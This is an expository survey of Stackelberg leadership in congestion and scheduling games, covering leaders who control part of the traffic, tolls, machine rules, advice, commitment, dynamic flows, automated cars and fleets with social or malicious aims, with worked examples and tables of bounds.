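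Stein and Tamir proved that a leader with α below 1/(m + 1) cannot lower this worst ratio. Their bound can be illustrated with four machines, two jobs of size 4 and twelve of size 1. The optimal schedule puts a load of 5 on every machine. A leader with less than a fifth of the load controls at most three small jobs, so it leaves at least one machine empty. Both large jobs can end up on that machine, giving it a load of 8, while the small jobs fill each of the other machines to 4. Neither large job gains by moving, because its new machine would also have a load of 8. If the leader controlled four small jobs, it could put one on each machine. The large jobs would then separate, and the schedule would be optimal.

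Once α reaches 1/m, the leader can keep the ratio strictly below the old worst case on every instance. Stein and Tamir obtain a more useful bound for a leader who controls the k largest jobs and spreads them so that their highest load is as low as possible. If selfish jobs then raise the highest load, it exceeds the average load by at most 1 − 1/m times the size of the largest selfish job, since that job would otherwise move. There are at least k + 1 jobs of that size or larger, so even an optimal schedule must put several of them on one machine when k is large. The result is a ratio of at most

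1 + (1 − 1/m) / (1 + ⌊k/m⌋)

where ⌊k/m⌋ is k/m rounded down. For ten machines and the twenty largest jobs, the bound is 1.3, compared with 1.82 without a leader. The leader may have to solve an NP-hard problem to schedule its jobs this way. With equal-sized players and total latency, as in Fotakis's model, the optimal assignment on parallel links is easy to compute when xℓ(x) is convex.

More control can raise the highest load if the leader has to use it. With two machines and jobs of sizes 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, every selfish equilibrium has the optimal highest load of 8. A leader who must control as much of the load as possible, up to 5/14, has to take one job of each size, and the highest load can then be 9. This happens when the controlled small job is on the more heavily loaded machine, which a selfish job of that size would leave.

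The same effect appeared in Stein and Tamir's experiments with 100 random instances of 20 machines and about 100 jobs. When the leader controlled the smallest jobs, which are best suited to filling gaps at the end, the highest load rose with the leader's share. Controlling the largest jobs worked much better, with average results of 1.16, 1.11 and 1.08 for 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the load. Stein and Tamir call these figures reduction factors, but they are probably ratios to a perfectly even load, since they fall as the leader's control increases.

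### Leaders who minimise their own delay

A company with a large share of the traffic can also predict how others will respond, and it may use this to reduce its own delay. Correa and Stier-Moses analysed such a company as a leader whose followers are each negligibly small. On any network with one origin and one destination, the leader's average latency is at least as high as the followers', because the followers choose the quickest routes after the leader has committed.

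Finding the leader's best selfish strategy is difficult, so Correa and Stier-Moses bounded its delay under any opt-restricted strategy. If latencies are polynomials of degree at most k, the leader's total delay is at most

[2/(k + 1)] · [2k/(k + 1)]ᵏ

times the total latency of the optimal flow for all traffic. This factor is 1 for linear latencies, 1.185 for degree 2 and 2.621 for degree 4. The comparison is a generous one for a small leader, whose delay we would expect to be a small part of the total. Even a leader with almost all of the traffic can do badly with steep latencies. In one family of examples on Braess's network, the leader's share tends to 1, but its delay under their version of LLF tends to 1.5 times the optimal total.

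*The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* studies how much a selfish leader increases total latency when two players split their traffic over parallel links with linear latencies. It compares the total latency when one player commits first with the total latency in the selfish equilibrium, where both players choose at the same time and each minimises its own delay.

In the paper's main example, the players have 0.6 and 0.4 units of traffic, and the links have latencies x and 6/5. If they choose simultaneously, each puts 0.4 on the first link. If the larger player leads, it puts all 0.6 there, and the other player moves 0.1 to the slower link.

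| | Simultaneous choice | Larger player leads |
|---|---|---|
| Larger player's delay | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Smaller player's delay | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Total latency | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The ratio is 93/88, or about 1.057, the highest possible for two links with linear latencies. The leader reduces its own total latency by 0.02 and raises the follower's by 0.07. This works only because the follower coordinates its traffic and moves some of it off the first link to limit its own losses. If 0.4 units of tiny users replaced the follower, all of them would stay on the first link, and the leader's best choice would be to put only 0.4 there. The total latency would then be 0.88 again.

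With any number of links, the ratio is at most 4/3. In an optimal flow with linear latencies, no link in use is more than twice as slow as another. Let q be the lowest latency among the links in use, and let the total traffic be one unit. The leader could enforce the optimal flow against a single follower, and the follower could always fit its traffic into the space the leader leaves below the optimal loads. Each player can therefore limit its own delay. Together these limits imply that the total latency is at most 2C(o) − q and also at most 2q, and the smaller of these bounds is never more than (4/3)C(o). The simultaneous equilibrium has a total latency of at least C(o), so the ratio is at most 4/3. A longer argument lowers this bound to 1.322, still well above 1.057. With steeper latencies, leadership can increase total latency more, and the paper gives an example with latencies x⁴ and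 5.67 in which the ratio is 1.169.

### When the best commitment is hard to find

A selfish leader also has to predict which equilibrium the followers will reach. The optimistic assumption is that they reach the one best for the leader, and the pessimistic assumption is that they reach the one worst for it. Suppose that three links have latency x and the leader can use only link A. One follower can use A or B, and another can use B or C. The leader has latency 1 if the followers choose B and C, and latency 2 if they choose A and B. In both cases, neither follower gains by switching. The optimistic value is therefore 1 and the pessimistic value is 2, even though the leader has no decision to make.

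Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games*, studied how hard it is to compute these values when each player picks one resource, such as a link or machine, and the leader minimises its own cost. The leader may commit to a definite choice or to probabilities, which the followers observe before they choose. The results are the same under both assumptions about ties:

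| Resources available | Costs as load grows | Definite choice | Probabilities allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all players | Increasing | Easy | Easy |
| Same for all players | May also fall | Easy | Hard to approximate |
| Different between players | Either | Hard to approximate | Hard to approximate |

"Easy" means that an algorithm finds the leader's best commitment in polynomial time. "Hard to approximate" means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a leader cost within any polynomial factor of the best. In the easiest case, everyone has the same resources and costs are increasing. A greedy algorithm then finds the best commitment, and the leader never gains by committing to a randomized strategy.

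When players have different resources, the problem is hard even if the leader has only one action and the same costs as the followers. The difficulty therefore lies in finding the followers' equilibrium that is best or worst for the leader, as in the example with three links. For the optimistic case, Castiglioni and colleagues give integer programs that performed well on larger games in their experiments, although the worst-case running time is exponential.

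The problem becomes hard again when routes have more than one link. *Leadership in Congestion Games* (2019) proves that the leader's cost is as hard to approximate when every action consists of just two resources, even if all players have the same options and costs increase with load.

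## Other ways to steer selfish players: tolls, machine rules, advice and commitment

Besides controlling part of the traffic, an authority can improve on a selfish equilibrium by charging for the use of links, changing how machines run their jobs, or recommending an assignment that players are free to ignore. These methods differ in what the authority must know and in whether the improvement lasts after the intervention ends.

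### Tolls

If each link has a toll of xℓ′(x), the delay that a user adds for others, calculated at the optimal load, then the optimal flow is an equilibrium. This assumes that users value one unit of delay at one unit of money. On Pigou's links, with latencies 1 and x, the toll on the second link is 1/2. When half of the traffic uses that link, its latency and toll add up to 1, which equals the latency of the first link.

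An authority that charges tolls does not need to control any traffic. To set fixed tolls, it must know the latency functions and the total demand, as an LLF leader must. To set a toll that varies with a link's current load, it needs to know only that link's latency function.

Tolls that induce the optimum still exist when users value time differently. Swamy proved the same for large players who split their traffic, even if the players have different origins and destinations. Such a player already accounts for the delay it causes its own traffic, so the toll has to cover only the delay it causes others. For players who cannot split their load, Swamy cites a result of Caragiannis and colleagues that on parallel links with linear latencies there may be no tolls that enforce the optimum.

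Tolls can be a heavy burden on users. Suppose links A, B and C again have latencies 8, 2 + 10x and 10x. In the optimal flow their latencies are 8, 5 and 4, so users of A would switch unless the tolls were at least 3 on B and 4 on C. These tolls reduce the total latency from 6 to 5.5, but each user's combined delay and toll rises from 6 to 8. Users gain only if the authority returns the revenue to them.

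With steep latencies, the necessary toll can be many times the average delay. If two links have latencies 1 and x¹⁰⁰, the toll on the steep link must be 0.99, while the average delay in the optimal flow is 0.055. The ratio grows without limit as the exponent rises.

A leader can reduce the tolls needed by routing its own traffic on the slowest links. On links A, B and C, an LLF leader with half of the traffic puts 0.3 on A and 0.2 on B. To complete the optimal flow, the followers must put 0.1 on B and 0.4 on C. They will do so if C has a toll of 1, because latency plus toll is then 5 on both B and C.

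| Instrument | Total latency | Highest toll | Followers' delay plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 6 |
| LLF with half of the traffic | 5.55 | – | 4.5 |
| Tolls | 5.5 | 4 | 8 |
| LLF and a toll | 5.5 | 1 | 5 |

Swamy showed that this combination enforces the optimum on any network with one origin and one destination, and that no user pays more than C(o)/α for the whole journey. The tolls only have to even out the latency differences between the routes left for the followers. LLF has already taken the slowest routes, so none of the remaining routes has a latency above C(o)/α in the optimal flow.

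For one unit of traffic, C(o) is the average delay in the optimal flow. A leader who controls half of the traffic and also uses tolls can therefore guarantee that nobody pays more than twice this average, however steep the latencies are. Tolls alone also enforce the optimum, but without this limit on what each user pays. A leader without tolls can be arbitrarily far from the optimum, as on the chains of blocks that Bonifaci and colleagues constructed.

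### Rules for machines

In *Decentralized utilitarian mechanisms for scheduling games*, Cole, Correa and colleagues (2015) object that tolls and leader control both need global knowledge of the system. They instead study coordination mechanisms, introduced by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati. Each machine follows a published rule for running the jobs that choose it. The rule may depend only on how long those jobs take on that machine and on their weights, which measure importance. A job may take longer on some machines than on others, and its owner picks the machine on which it will finish soonest. The aim is to keep the weighted sum of completion times low.

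Suppose job A takes 2 hours on machine 1 and 3 hours on machine 2, while job B takes 3 hours and can run only on machine 1. If machine 1 runs the shorter job first, A chooses it and finishes after 2 hours, and B finishes after 5. The completion times add up to 7 hours. If A used machine 2 instead, both jobs would finish after 3 hours, for a total of 6.

If machine 1 instead divides its capacity equally among its unfinished jobs, A would need 4 hours there because both jobs would run at half speed. A's owner therefore prefers machine 2, and the schedule is optimal. Sharing would delay A by 2 hours on machine 1, the same delay that A would cause B under the old rule. The new rule therefore works like a toll, except that A would lose time instead of money.

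Cole and colleagues proved the following guarantees, relative to the best schedule that a central planner could choose:

| Rule on each machine | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Smith's rule: run jobs in order of processing time divided by weight, lowest first | 4 |
| Proportional sharing: divide capacity among unfinished jobs in proportion to weight | 2.618 |
| Random order that favours jobs with a low ratio of time to weight | 2.133 |

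Once the jobs have chosen their machines, no rule gives a lower weighted sum of completion times than Smith's. For three jobs on one machine with processing times 4, 2 and 2 and weights 7, 3 and 2, the sum is 62 under Smith's rule and 86 under proportional sharing. Sharing has the better guarantee because it leads jobs to choose better machines, which in the worst case outweighs the delays it causes. Cole and colleagues show that no rule that runs jobs one after another in a deterministic order, without idle time, can guarantee less than 4.

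The random rule gives a similar incentive without holding up finished jobs. It runs one job before another with a probability that depends on their ratios of time to weight. In the example, A would go first on machine 1 with probability 3/5. Its expected completion time there would be 2 + (2/5) × 3 = 3.2 hours, so machine 2 is still the better choice. Another disadvantage of Smith's rule is that there may be no equilibrium unless jobs choose machines at random, whereas the other two rules always have an equilibrium without randomising.

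These rules charge a job only for the delay it causes on its own machine, not for driving other jobs to other machines, so the outcome is not always optimal. Local rules do much worse if the aim is to finish the last job early. In *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling*, Azar, Jain and Mirrokni proved that if each of m machines orders its jobs using only their processing times there, the last job can finish m/2 times as late as in the best schedule. They reduced this factor to at most 2 log₂ m + 4 by having each machine start with the jobs for which it is nearly the fastest. This requires each machine to know how long its jobs would take elsewhere.

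### Advice that only some players follow

An authority may also be able to do no more than make a recommendation. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, model such a campaign in four steps:

1. The authority proposes an action to every player.
2. Each player independently accepts with probability α and switches to the proposed action.
3. The other players settle into an equilibrium among themselves while those who accepted stay put.
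4. Everyone is then free to move. Players switch to their best responses, one at a time, until they reach an equilibrium of the whole game.

The authority therefore controls a random fraction of the players, and only for a time. In the basic model of selfish routing, this would not reduce total latency permanently, because all selfish equilibria have the same total latency. On Pigou's links, for example, users who followed advice to take the constant link would later return to the other link. Temporary control can bring a lasting improvement only in games with both good and bad equilibria, by moving players from a bad one to a good one.

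One such game is fair cost sharing, in which the users of a link split its fixed cost equally. Suppose n players choose between a link that costs 1 and a link that costs n. If they all use the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move. If one player follows advice to take the cheap link, the others all switch because they would pay at most 1/2 there. When the campaign ends, each player pays 1/n and nobody wants to go back.

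In general networks, the worst equilibrium of this game can cost about n times the optimum, and even the best can cost about log n times the optimum. Balcan and colleagues proved that if the authority advertises the optimal solution, the expected final cost is at most on the order of (log n)/α times the optimum.

The proof starts from the links used in the optimal solution. After step 2, about a fraction α of each link's intended users are already on it, so another player who joins them has a cost of at most about 1/α times its share in the optimal solution. In equilibrium, no other player's cost can exceed the cost of this option, so the total cost after step 3 is of order 1/α times the optimum.

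Balcan and colleagues bound the cost after step 4 using a potential, a quantity that falls whenever a player switches to a cheaper route. A link with cost c and x users adds c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) to the potential. The potential is at least the total cost and at most about log n times it, so the free moves in step 4 can raise the cost by at most a factor of about log n. The same guarantee holds if each link also has a delay proportional to its load.

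A consensus game instead has a sharp threshold. Each player chooses red or blue and pays 1 for every neighbour with the other colour. Suppose all players have many neighbours and the authority advises everyone to choose red. If α is above 1/2, then with high probability most of each remaining player's neighbours have accepted, so the remaining players turn red too and the optimal outcome lasts.

If α is below 1/2, the campaign can fail completely. Balcan and colleagues describe two equally large groups, one red and one blue, with links between all members of the same group and relatively few between the groups. Blue players who ignore the advice still have mostly blue neighbours, so they stay blue. Those who had turned red go back to blue after the campaign.

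Scheduling can be harder still. Balcan and colleagues give an example with n jobs and n machines in which each job is very fast on one machine and slow on all the others. Even if all but two of the jobs follow the advice, those two can end up on each other's fast machines. Neither gains by moving alone, because the other job is running slowly on its fast machine, and the last job finishes far later than necessary.

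In Fotakis's three-player game, the optimum is itself an equilibrium, so a leader who had reached it by controlling one player could then release that player. When the optimum is not an equilibrium, a leader has to keep control permanently to enforce it.

### Commitment in general games

A leader who wants to raise its own payoff, like the leading firm in Stackelberg's duopoly, may do better by committing to a probability for each action than by committing to a single action. In the following game, the leader chooses a row and the follower a column. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

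| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which is better for it in either column. The follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 4. The leader can do better still by playing Top with probability 2/3 and Bottom with probability 1/3. Left and Right then give the follower the same expected payoff, and if the follower chooses Right, the leader gets 14/3 on average, or about 4.67. The leader can guarantee almost this much by playing Top slightly less often, so that the follower strictly prefers Right.

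Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best such commitment against one follower. Their method solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the probabilities that maximise the leader's payoff while keeping that action a best response. For Right, with p the probability of Top, the program maximises 5p + 4(1 − p) subject to 2(1 − p) ≥ p, and the solution is p = 2/3. For Left, the leader's highest payoff is 2. The leader then uses the commitment with the highest payoff across all the programs.

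In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well against one follower as in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. This can fail if the leader must commit to a single action. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a leader who commits to heads always loses, but one who commits to a fair coin toss does as well as in simultaneous play.

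Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, found an easy proof by merging the separate linear programs into one. In the merged program, the leader commits to probabilities for pairs of actions, draws a pair and tells the follower its part. The follower must have no reason to disobey, but the leader faces no such condition. Every correlated equilibrium meets the program's conditions, so the leader's best payoff in the program is at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium. That payoff is an average over the recommendations. The leader could have obtained the payoff for each recommendation by ordinary commitment, so the best ordinary commitment is at least as good as the average.

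The method requires the complete payoff table and a single follower whose preferences the leader knows. If the follower may be one of several types and the leader does not know which, the problem is NP-hard. With several followers who reach an equilibrium among themselves, even finding a good approximation is hard in general. Routing has many followers and possibly a very large number of routes, so the method does not suit it.

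### Small payments to players who learn

Real players may not start in equilibrium or reply perfectly to a commitment. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) assume only that the players learn over many rounds, so that each player's average payoff comes close to what its best fixed action would have earned against the others' actual choices. A mediator watches the players and may pay them, but the average payment per round must shrink towards zero.

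The mediator selects a target equilibrium, which gives each player a target action. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the mediator pays a small bonus b to every player who chose their target action, plus 1 if anyone else did not choose theirs. The payment of 1 covers whatever a player might lose because others have not yet switched, so the target action is at least b better than any other action, whatever the others do. In the cost-sharing example, the mediator would compensate players on the cheap link until everyone had moved there, and then pay only the bonus.

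With common learning methods, a player's average loss relative to its best fixed action is of order 1/√T after T rounds. Each round in which a player avoids its target action adds at least b to its loss, so players can be off target in at most about a 1/(b√T) fraction of rounds. The average payment is at most about b + 1/(b√T), and this bound is smallest when b is of order T^(−1/4). The average payment and the share of rounds off target then both shrink at this rate, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

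The total payment still grows with the number of rounds, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is always enough. The mediator must also know the game and have a bound on how badly the players learn, but unlike the authority in the advertising model, it does not need anyone to obey. Its payments can fade because the target is an equilibrium. The optimal flow on Pigou's links is not an equilibrium, so a toll there has to stay in place.

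### Tuning a network by trial and error

An authority that can change tolls or capacities only within limits may be unable to enforce the optimum, and then has to search for good settings. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that compares the total cost at nearby settings. It changes all the settings slightly in a random direction, computes the selfish equilibrium, and does the same in the opposite direction. After several such comparisons, it moves the settings in the direction that appears to lower the cost.

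Most alternatives that look faster use derivatives, which may not exist at the points where users start or stop using a route. Suppose that one unit of traffic chooses between a link with latency x and a link whose constant latency θ the authority can set. For θ between 0 and 1, users put θ units on the first link, and the total latency is θ. For θ above 1, they all use the first link, and the total latency stays at 1. The graph of total latency has a kink at θ = 1. A large network can have a great many such kinks.

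Masiha and colleagues prove that their method approaches settings that small changes can improve almost no further, though these may not be the best settings overall. They tested it on three road networks, where the authority had a fixed amount of capacity to distribute among the links. On a network with 82 links and about 31 million possible routes, the method reached a total cost similar to that of an earlier method based on derivatives. Each step was about 23 times as fast and used 0.28 gigabytes of memory instead of 10.2.

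The equilibria in these tests came from a computer model, so the authority still needs to know the latency functions and the demand. Measuring equilibria in real traffic instead would remove this requirement, but drivers would have to settle into a new equilibrium for each setting the method tries.

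## 2010 to 2026: queues, automated cars and fleets

The basic model assumes that traffic fills every link of its route at once and flows forever, whereas a real rush hour begins, builds up queues and ends. In *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time*, Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich (2010) designed a leader strategy for traffic that changes over time in this way. Their leader is the network manager, who controls no vehicles but sets the capacity of each link before the users choose their routes. Later authors returned to leaders who control vehicles, and asked which vehicles these might be and whether their owners would want to reduce everyone's delay.

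### Traffic that takes time to move

In this model each link has a fixed travel time and a capacity, the highest rate at which traffic can leave it. When traffic enters faster than that, the excess waits in a first-come, first-served queue. Users set out from a single origin at a constant rate. Each is negligibly small and takes the route that gets it to the destination earliest, given the queues it will meet on the way.

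Suppose that 20 cars a minute set out for half an hour, 600 cars in all, and that each of two roads can release 10 cars a minute. Apart from queueing, the first road takes no time and the second takes 30 minutes. Selfish drivers all choose the first road, because the wait there reaches 30 minutes only for the last car, and it takes an hour for all of them to arrive. If a planner sent half of the cars that set out in the first 15 minutes over the second road and the rest over the first, everyone would arrive within 45 minutes.

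With a constant inflow, the quickest way to move a given amount of traffic is to choose a fixed rate for each route and send traffic at that rate for as long as it can still arrive in time. In the strategy of Bhaskar and colleagues, the manager computes this flow and then lowers every link's capacity to the rate at which the flow uses it. The quickest flow is still possible, but selfish users have no spare capacity to crowd into and cannot use any link that the quickest flow avoids. If cars set out faster than the quickest flow can take them, the manager must also narrow the entrance to the network.

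With these capacities, the last selfish user's arrival time is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times that of the last user in the quickest flow. No bound was known in 2010 for networks with unchanged capacities. The strategy does not enforce the quickest flow, because traffic above a link's capacity can still enter the link and queue. It changes nothing on the two roads above, because the quickest flow already uses both at full capacity. Selfish drivers there still take 4/3 of the best possible time.

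The bound comes from comparing how fast users set out with how fast they arrive. Let r be the rate at which they set out, and let w be the capacity of the routes that are quickest at some moment, as a fraction of r. Let Q be the rate at which the queues grow from one departing user to the next, added up over all links. If T is the time at which the last selfish user arrives and T* the time in the quickest flow, then for some stage of the rush hour

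T*/T ≥ 1 − wQ/r

On parallel links, traffic queues only once, so Q is the traffic that does not get through, (1 − w)r. The right side is then 1 − w(1 − w), which is at least 3/4, and the two roads above are the worst case. On longer routes, users may queue at one narrow link after another, and Q can be as large as r ln(1/w). The product w ln(1/w) is at most 1/e, reached at w = 1/e, so T*/T ≥ 1 − 1/e, which is the theorem. Ronald Koch and Martin Skutella had already found an example that reaches this ratio.

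The guarantee for total delay, the sum of all arrival times, is 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16. It follows from two rough estimates, that the average user arrives no earlier than T*/2 even in the best schedule and that no selfish user arrives later than e/(e − 1) times T*. The actual loss can be much smaller. On the two roads, the average arrival time is 30 minutes with selfish drivers and 26.25 minutes in the best schedule.

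The proof does not require the target to be the quickest flow. A manager who has only a reasonably good flow of the same simple form can set the capacities to match it, and the same factor applies to that flow's completion time.

In this model, the harm done by selfish routing depends on how we measure it. One measure, which matters in an evacuation, is the number of people who have got out by a given moment. On a network with n junctions, this number can fall short of the best possible by a factor of order log n. Antonsen (2015), in *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows*, points out that the model also has a weakness for road traffic, because its queues take up no space. A real queue can grow back past a junction and block drivers who were not heading for the bottleneck.

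### Automated cars that take up less room

A leader of the original kind needs vehicles that follow its instructions, and automated cars are an obvious candidate. They also change the congestion itself. Automated cars that communicate can drive in platoons with shorter gaps, so a link's delay depends on which cars use it as well as on how many. Kolarich and Mehr, whose extension of Scale covers this case, use the latency

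af + hg + b

for a link with f automated and g human-driven cars. The ratio μ = a/h measures how much delay an automated car adds compared with a human-driven one. It is 1 if the two are alike. Kolarich and Mehr cite a study in which platoons raised road capacity up to threefold, which would correspond to a μ of about 1/3.

Their leader controls the automated cars, which make up a fraction α of the traffic on every journey. It computes the optimal flow for both kinds of car together, then sends enough automated cars over each link to make up α times the link's total optimal load. This can put the wrong kind of car on a link. Suppose the optimal flow puts only automated cars on a link with b = 0, and μ is 1/3. If the leader controls half of the traffic, it supplies half of this load. Even if human drivers supply exactly the other half, the link's latency is twice its latency in the optimal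 flow.

The proof is the link-by-link comparison that Bonifaci and colleagues used for Scale, with the least favourable mix of cars assumed on every link. If μ is the smallest ratio on any link and is at least 1/2, the total latency is at most

[2αμ(1 + z) − α²μ(1 − μ)] / [α²(1 − μ)² + α(5μ − 1) − 2μ(1 − z)], with z = √(1 − α)

times the optimum. For μ = 1 this is the known bound for Scale with linear latencies. When μ is below 1/2, other formulas apply unless α is large. The table gives the resulting guarantees. Its second column shows an earlier bound, 4μ/(4μ − 1), for the case in which all cars are selfish, including the automated ones.

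| Delay added by an automated car, μ | All cars selfish | Leader with 25% | Leader with 50% | Leader with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.29 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2.54 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/5 | no bound | 7.04 | 3.03 | 2 |

The guarantees get worse as automated cars become more compact, because more depends on putting them in the right places. The optimum in the comparison also benefits from compact cars, so a worse guarantee does not mean that they make traffic slower. If μ is below 1/4 and the leader controls too few cars, the method gives no finite bound. The minimum share is 13 per cent for μ = 1/5 and 41 per cent for μ = 1/10.

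Kolarich and Mehr did not establish whether any of these bounds is tight for μ below 1, so the true worst cases may be milder. The bounds also cover only linear latencies, whereas road latencies are usually modeled as polynomials of degree 4.

### Travellers who may refuse

Human drivers with a navigation app could also serve as controlled traffic, but they can ignore its advice. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), in *TASR*, model a routing platform that knows how likely each group of travellers is to accept a recommendation, a probability they call the group's trust. A group that refuses takes the route it believes is quickest, but it cannot see what the others are doing. Unlike followers in the basic model, the groups that refuse therefore do not reach an equilibrium around the leader's traffic.

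The platform first computes the optimal flow assuming full compliance and ranks its routes from fastest to slowest. It then predicts where travellers with no trust will go. It recommends the faster routes to groups with little trust, who are more likely to follow a recommendation when the route is fast, and uses the fully compliant travellers to fill what remains.

Brown and colleagues tested this method on models of the road networks of Sioux Falls, Chicago and Sydney, with latencies of degree 4. They divided travellers into five groups with trust of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. To run LLF and Scale on the same travellers, they treated groups with at least 50 per cent trust as fully controlled and the rest as selfish. The table shows average total travel time for many origins and destinations, at an average demand of 5 or 10 units per link.

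| Network and demand per link | TASR | LLF | Scale | Everyone complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, 5 | 9,931 | 9,944 | 9,940 | 8,211 |
| Sioux Falls, 10 | 17,491 | 17,487 | 36,638 | 15,438 |
| Chicago, 5 | 33,936 | 35,429 | 61,168 | 30,908 |
| Chicago, 10 | 58,756 | 58,898 | 112,053 | 55,604 |
| Sydney, 5 | 31.4 million | 35.0 million | 71.9 million | 26.4 million |
| Sydney, 10 | 72.6 million | 82.4 million | 182.6 million | 64.8 million |

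On the Sydney network the new method beat LLF by 10 to 12 per cent. On Sioux Falls the difference between the two was far smaller than the variation between runs. In a simpler test on Sioux Falls, with one origin, one destination and four parallel routes, the average journey took 19.29 minutes with TASR, 19.32 with Scale and 19.33 with LLF. Full compliance would have cut it to 19.00. Knowing each group's trust therefore helped noticeably only on the largest network.

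The figures for Scale are surprisingly high. On the busier Sydney network, its total is 2.8 times the total with full compliance. The limit for selfish equilibria with latencies of degree 4 is 2.151, and Scale cannot raise it. The simulated travellers must therefore have chosen worse routes than well-informed selfish drivers would. The results are better evidence about people who act on mistaken beliefs than about the followers in Roughgarden's model.

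Brown and colleagues also let trust change after each trip, depending on how the chosen route compared with the one travellers would have picked themselves. Starting from 50 per cent, trust in the platform's advice rose to 100 per cent after about 12 trips at moderate demand and 23 at high demand. At high demand it rose faster under all the other strategies. They attribute this to a slight trade-off, in which lower overall congestion comes with somewhat longer individual trips. They chose the rule for updating trust themselves rather than estimating it from real drivers' behaviour.

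Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, applied the question of trust to the decision-makers within a single vehicle. The vehicle may have a human driver, a driver-assistance system, a remote operator and a fully automated mode. All of them want the quickest route for the vehicle, but they have different beliefs about the traffic. At every junction, a central system decides which of them chooses the next road, but it cannot choose the road itself.

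The system draws a mode at random, observes its choice, and calculates how much more travel time that choice adds to the network than the best available one would. Modes that have recently added little travel time are more likely to be drawn again. In the paper's small example, one mode chooses a 24-minute route over a 30-minute one, although the slower route would give a network total of 78 minutes instead of 83. Because this was the worst available choice, the mode's probability drops to zero and the system switches to the other mode.

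Brown and Das simulated vehicles with two to six modes on the networks of Anaheim, Sioux Falls and Chicago. They set existing traffic at 25, 75 or 150 per cent of capacity and repeated each setting 500 times. They report that the method consistently reduced congestion and generally did better than the alternatives, especially in heavy traffic. Their measure adds up the travel times of the links without weighting them by the number of vehicles, so it is not the total latency of the basic model. The system's influence is also limited, because if all the modes hold the same beliefs, they choose the same road whichever is in charge.

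### Fleets with their own aims

A company that owns many automated cars may have no interest in reducing everyone's delay. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) describes a fleet's aim by two weights, one on the travel time of its own vehicles and one on that of human drivers. A social fleet gives both the same positive weight, like the leader in most of this literature. A selfish fleet ignores human drivers. A malicious fleet tries to slow them down, and a disruptive fleet tries to slow them down while also reducing its own travel time.

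They also distinguish two ways of routing a fleet, either of which can go with any of these aims. A fleet that acts as a Stackelberg leader commits to an assignment that takes into account the equilibrium human drivers will eventually reach. A fleet they call myopic routes day by day. It predicts only what human drivers will do today, perhaps by assuming that they will repeat yesterday's choices, and then picks the best assignment for today, so in effect it moves second.

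Day-by-day routing needs much less information than a leader strategy and is often easier to compute. In simple settings it tends to settle into a state in which neither the fleet nor the drivers want to change their routes. A leader may do better in the long run, but only after human drivers have adjusted, which can take an unknown number of days. A day-by-day fleet can benefit during the adjustment period. Jamróz and Kucharski consider it an open question which approach does better on average.

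The difference is clearest for a malicious fleet. Suppose one unit of human drivers and one unit of fleet vehicles share two identical roads with latency x². If the fleet commits to a fixed assignment, it does no harm, because human drivers spread out around it until both roads carry one unit and have latency 1. If the fleet instead sends all its vehicles down one road, chosen each day by coin toss, human drivers can do no better than split evenly. One road then has latency 2.25 and the other 0.25, so the human drivers' average delay rises to 1.25 and the fleet's own delay to 2.25. Jamróz and Kucharski prove that a malicious leader on two such roads always does best by randomising between sending all its vehicles down one road and sending them all down the other.

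A malicious fleet that routes day by day would send all its cars to the road with more human drivers, then follow those drivers as they gradually moved away. The authors expect this to harm human drivers at least as much as the coin toss, and to be harder to notice because traffic would be less erratic.

In their main theorem, a city observes only the total traffic on each route but knows the size and aim of a fleet that routes day by day. The city can work out how many fleet vehicles are on each route if the fleet gives its own travel time more weight than that of human drivers, as the fleets it would most want to find do. The delay on each route must also rise with its traffic, and the routes must be sufficiently distinct. For a social fleet this is impossible. Suppose that the optimal flow puts 60 cars on one road and 40 on another, and that the fleet has 30 cars. Human drivers may have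 split 60 to 10 or 30 to 40. In both cases the fleet completes the optimal flow, so the city sees 60 and 40 and cannot tell which split occurred.

### Altruistic vehicles at a motorway bottleneck

Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, studied a leader at a single motorway bottleneck, where an entrance lies just before an exit and cars joining and leaving have to cross each other's paths. Through drivers in the lane nearest the ramps can stay there or move over to the next lane. In the cases analysed, too many selfish drivers move over. A share p of the through vehicles is automated, and the leader, a central controller, chooses their lanes to minimise the total delay of all vehicles at the bottleneck.

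In the paper's numerical example, total delay stays the same until p reaches about 60 per cent, because up to that point each automated vehicle that stays in the slow lane merely allows a human driver to leave it. Delay then falls quickly and reaches its minimum at about 70 per cent.

The same effect makes some leader strategies useless on parallel links, as the formulas for the two thresholds confirm. The first threshold equals the share of through drivers who would stay in the lane at the selfish equilibrium, and the second equals the share who stay in the optimal flow.

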